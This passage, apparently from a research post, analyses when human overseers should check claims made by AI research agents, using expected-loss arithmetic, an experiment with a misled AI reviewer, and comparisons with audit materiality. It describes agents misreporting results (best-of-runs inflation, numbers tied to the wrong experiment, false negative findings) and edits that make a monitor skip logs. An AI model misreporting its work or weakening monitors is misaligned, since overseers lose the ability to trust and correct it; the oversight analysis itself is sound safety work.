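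Changes to evaluations need a check because an error in an evaluation makes other errors harder to catch. Suppose a company tries 1,000 training settings a year like the one in the table, without checking any of them beforehand. With r at 0.95, each setting costs the company $300 on average, or $300,000 a year for all of them. If a faulty evaluation lowers r to 0.5, the total rises to $3 million a year. The fault costs the company an extra $2.7 million a year even if it never releases an unsafe model.

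The same reasoning covers changes to the oversight itself, such as an edit that makes a monitor skip certain logs. Errors in rewards and training data also persist, because the next model learns from them. Even trivial edits to these parts of the pipeline can be worth checking. If an agent only renames a variable in the grading code, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking the code, the other figures in the table still justify spending $720 on checking.

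Finally, some claims get their first real test when people start using the model. One is the claim that a model will behave well with powers it never had in testing. Nothing can catch an error before deployment, so r is zero. A safer, indirect test beforehand helps only as far as it predicts real behaviour, a trade-off Griffin describes in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*.

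### Negative results

When an agent wrongly reports that a method works, other people may discover the mistake when they try to use it, but a false report that a method fails gives them a reason to stop looking. Suppose p is 0.4, s is 0.7 and L is $100,000 in both cases. If later work would catch 90 per cent of false successes but only 5 per cent of false failures, checking a reported success is worth $2,800 and checking a reported failure is worth $26,600.

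Agents often make this kind of mistake, as they did in most of the alphaXiv abstracts that reported no significant effect. But an overseer doesn't have to recheck every failed idea, because most abandoned ideas would have been worth little and the team can often try something else that works as well. Checking becomes important when the result closes a whole line of research.

Weakening a claim often takes less work than checking it. Suppose an agent tests a filter that appears to add 0.5 points, with a standard error of 1.5. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −2.4 to 3.4 points, which includes the two-point gain the team hoped for. If the agent reports the interval instead of writing that the filter does not help, the team can see that the question is still open.

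A negative result in safety research needs to be checked if it helps allow a release. For example, a report that researchers found no sign of deception may allow a release to go ahead, which makes the report part of the safety assessment.

### Small flaws and borrowed claims

If a flaw costs $2 per result, checking a single result is not worth even one minute of an expert's time at $150 an hour. But if the flaw is in a script that produces 50,000 results, it costs $100,000. The overseer therefore has to apply the rule to the script, because applying it to each result separately would leave all of them unchecked.

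Small errors also add up faster when they all point the same way. Ten independent errors of 0.3 points typically add up to about one point if each is as likely to raise a score as to lower it, but to three points if they all raise it. Agents that report the best of several runs produce errors that all raise the score.

A claim that was safe to leave unchecked can become important when later work relies on it. Suppose an agent notes in passing that longer training texts do not help with mathematics, and nobody plans to act on this. A year later, thirty projects costing $20,000 each have taken it for granted, so L, the loss if the claim is wrong, has grown from nothing to $600,000. The overseer was right not to check the claim at first, but somebody should have reconsidered that decision when the first project relied on it.

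A company could guard against this by recording whether anyone has checked a claim, and how. A claim that nobody has managed to verify may still be true. *Beyond fabrication* describes an automatic checker that traced numbers in agents' papers to their source. Most of the claims it could not certify did have a traceable source.

The record should also describe the check. In the same papers, most unsupported numbers were real values that the agents had attached to the wrong experiment, metric or run. A check only for whether the number appeared somewhere in the agent's files accepted almost all of them, so s was close to zero for that kind of error.

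Summaries can turn unverified claims into an apparent consensus. In a second model, Kuhle considers an AI system that reports the majority answer of many papers to a yes-or-no question. Suppose careful papers are each right 80 per cent of the time, independently of one another, while the other papers copy an AI system's answer. When that answer is wrong, the majority is still right if less than 37.5 per cent of the papers copy it.

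If an AI reviewer has already rejected half of the papers that disagree with it, this limit falls to about 17 per cent. If it rejects more than three-quarters of them, the summary repeats the AI system's mistake even if nobody copied it. These figures are theoretical and assume that every paper counts equally. Giving more weight to original work would make the summary more reliable, but that requires knowing which papers are original.

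### Does the rule hold up?

Some losses can't sensibly be given a number. If L is unlimited, almost any chance of error justifies unlimited checking, and an overseer can no longer use the rule to decide when to stop. The best response is to limit the probability of disaster instead of putting a number on the loss. Suppose a company accepts at most one chance in 10,000 that a release ends in catastrophe, and the decision depends on 20 claims. It could then allow each claim at most one chance in 200,000 of being wrong and leading to catastrophe.

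If a mistake in the grading code would lead to catastrophe one time in 100, a check that finds 80 per cent of errors leaves a risk of 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.01, or about one in 28,000. To reach one in 200,000, the company's checks would have to find about 97 per cent of errors. If no available check is that good, the company should delay the release or restrict what the model can do. Somebody still has to choose the limit of one in 10,000, and the one in 100 is a guess, but the calculation shows when a check is inadequate, however much the company spends on it.

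For new kinds of work, nobody knows p, but often an overseer only needs to know whether it is high enough for a check to pay for itself. A ten-hour review of the grading edit costs $1,500 and pays if p is above about one in 4,800, so an overseer who can't tell whether p is 1 or 5 per cent can still be confident that the review is worthwhile. For the training setting, a one-hour check costs $150 and pays if p is above one in six. If p could be anywhere from 10 to 30 per cent, the overseer may well decide wrongly, but the mistake costs at most $120 on average.

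The overseer can also learn p by checking. Under the standard statistical rule used in *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a reviewer can be 95 per cent confident that an error rate is below some level once the number of consecutive checks without an error reaches about three divided by that level. That means 18 checks for the training setting, so an agent could earn the overseer's trust within days, but about 14,400 for the grading edit, which is hardly practical. A new model may make different errors, in which case the overseer has to start the count again.

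If the overseer has to guess how reliable an agent is, it is better to guess too low. In Lijo's model of checking, overestimating the agent's reliability by a factor of ten causes almost five times as much loss as underestimating it by the same factor. This holds when errors are common enough to justify some checking under either estimate.

The formula also assumes that a check and the later stages miss errors independently, so it overstates the check's value if they miss the same ones. Suppose a trial run finds 90 per cent of bad training settings, but only 20 per cent of the few that the team would miss during the full run. The trial run is then worth $60 rather than the $270 the formula gives. An overseer can correct for this by estimating s only for errors that would otherwise get through, and should prefer checks that work differently from the later stages. If many claims depend on the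 same assumption, as the ten safety studies did, the overseer should treat that assumption as a separate claim.

The most serious objection is that someone has to decide which claims to check, and with thousands of claims, that may be an agent. Lijo's experiment suggests how this could go wrong. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short AI-written financial briefs containing nine figures each. It was told to count each look-up as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. With those values, checking a whole brief saves time on average when more than 4.5 per cent of briefs contain an error.

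When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, the reviewer mostly followed this arithmetic. At 2 per cent, it checked nothing in three-quarters of its reviews, and at 10 per cent or more it always checked everything. Lijo then told the reviewer that the rate was 3 per cent when it was really 30. The reviewer checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5 per cent of the briefs kept a wrong figure, compared with none when it was told the true rate.

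A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the rate unverified and then checked nothing. The experiment was small and used one reviewer model and errors Lijo had planted. Still, it suggests that a capable agent can apply the rule correctly and leave the wrong claims unchecked.

A company can rely less on the agent's judgement by choosing what to review based on where a change is made. Software can require human review of every edit to the grading code, rewards or monitors, even if the agent thinks the edit is unimportant. Agents could be allowed to add claims to the review list but not to remove any. For a decision such as a release, people can list the claims it relies on, which is much quicker than sorting everything the pipeline produced. That list may still omit an assumption that nobody wrote down.

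### Reversibility and materiality

Experts from AI companies, governments and universities who met in Singapore in May 2026 gave similar advice for overseeing AI agents. They recommend that people make decisions at defined points, chosen based on how risky, reversible and sensitive an agent's actions are. People can relax these requirements as the agent proves reliable. In the formula, risk corresponds to p and L, reversible actions have a low L, and a good record is evidence of a low p.

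The formula also accounts for how many errors human review would find. People who receive too many approval requests start approving them without looking, so the share of errors they find falls towards zero and their review is worth almost nothing, however high the stakes. The Singapore advice also concerns actions, while a research pipeline mostly produces claims. When an agent writes "the evaluation found no problems", there is no action to reverse, but the claim may lead to an irreversible release.

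Financial auditors have faced this problem for longer, since they can't check every transaction of a large company. They plan their work around "material" errors. The US Supreme Court has held that a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably have seen it as significantly changing the overall information available. A material fact is therefore close to a decision-relevant claim.

Under *AS 2105*, a standard the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board sets for audits of listed companies in the United States, an auditor sets a materiality limit, in dollars, for the financial statements as a whole and a lower limit, called "tolerable misstatement", for individual accounts. The lower limit is meant to make it unlikely that undetected errors add up to a material one. For example, if a total error of $5 million would be material, an auditor who ignored anything below that sum in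 each of ten accounts could miss almost $50 million in errors.

An AI company could use the same method in a safety assessment, allowing each evaluation an error well below the size that would change the release decision. The PCAOB also requires auditors to consider errors from earlier years and to revise their limits if new information changes what would matter to investors. Similarly, the company would reassess an old research result whenever a new project starts to rely on it.

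A small error can still matter. Many companies treated errors below 5 per cent as immaterial. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) accepts this as a first step but rejects relying on it alone. An error of 2 per cent may matter if it turns a loss into a profit or hides a failure to meet analysts' expectations. Similarly, an error of 0.2 points on a safety test matters if it lifts a model over the release threshold.

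The comparison with auditing is weaker in other respects. Auditors can express most errors in money, but no common unit measures both a biased dataset and a mistaken explanation. According to the PCAOB standard, auditors ordinarily can't design procedures to find errors that matter only for qualitative reasons, and safety research probably has many such errors.

Auditing also shows how much room there is for argument over what matters. Managers who find an error above 5 per cent of earnings often still judge it immaterial, arguing that earnings were unusually low that year. An AI company that decides for itself which claims to check could find similar reasons to skip a check that would delay a release.
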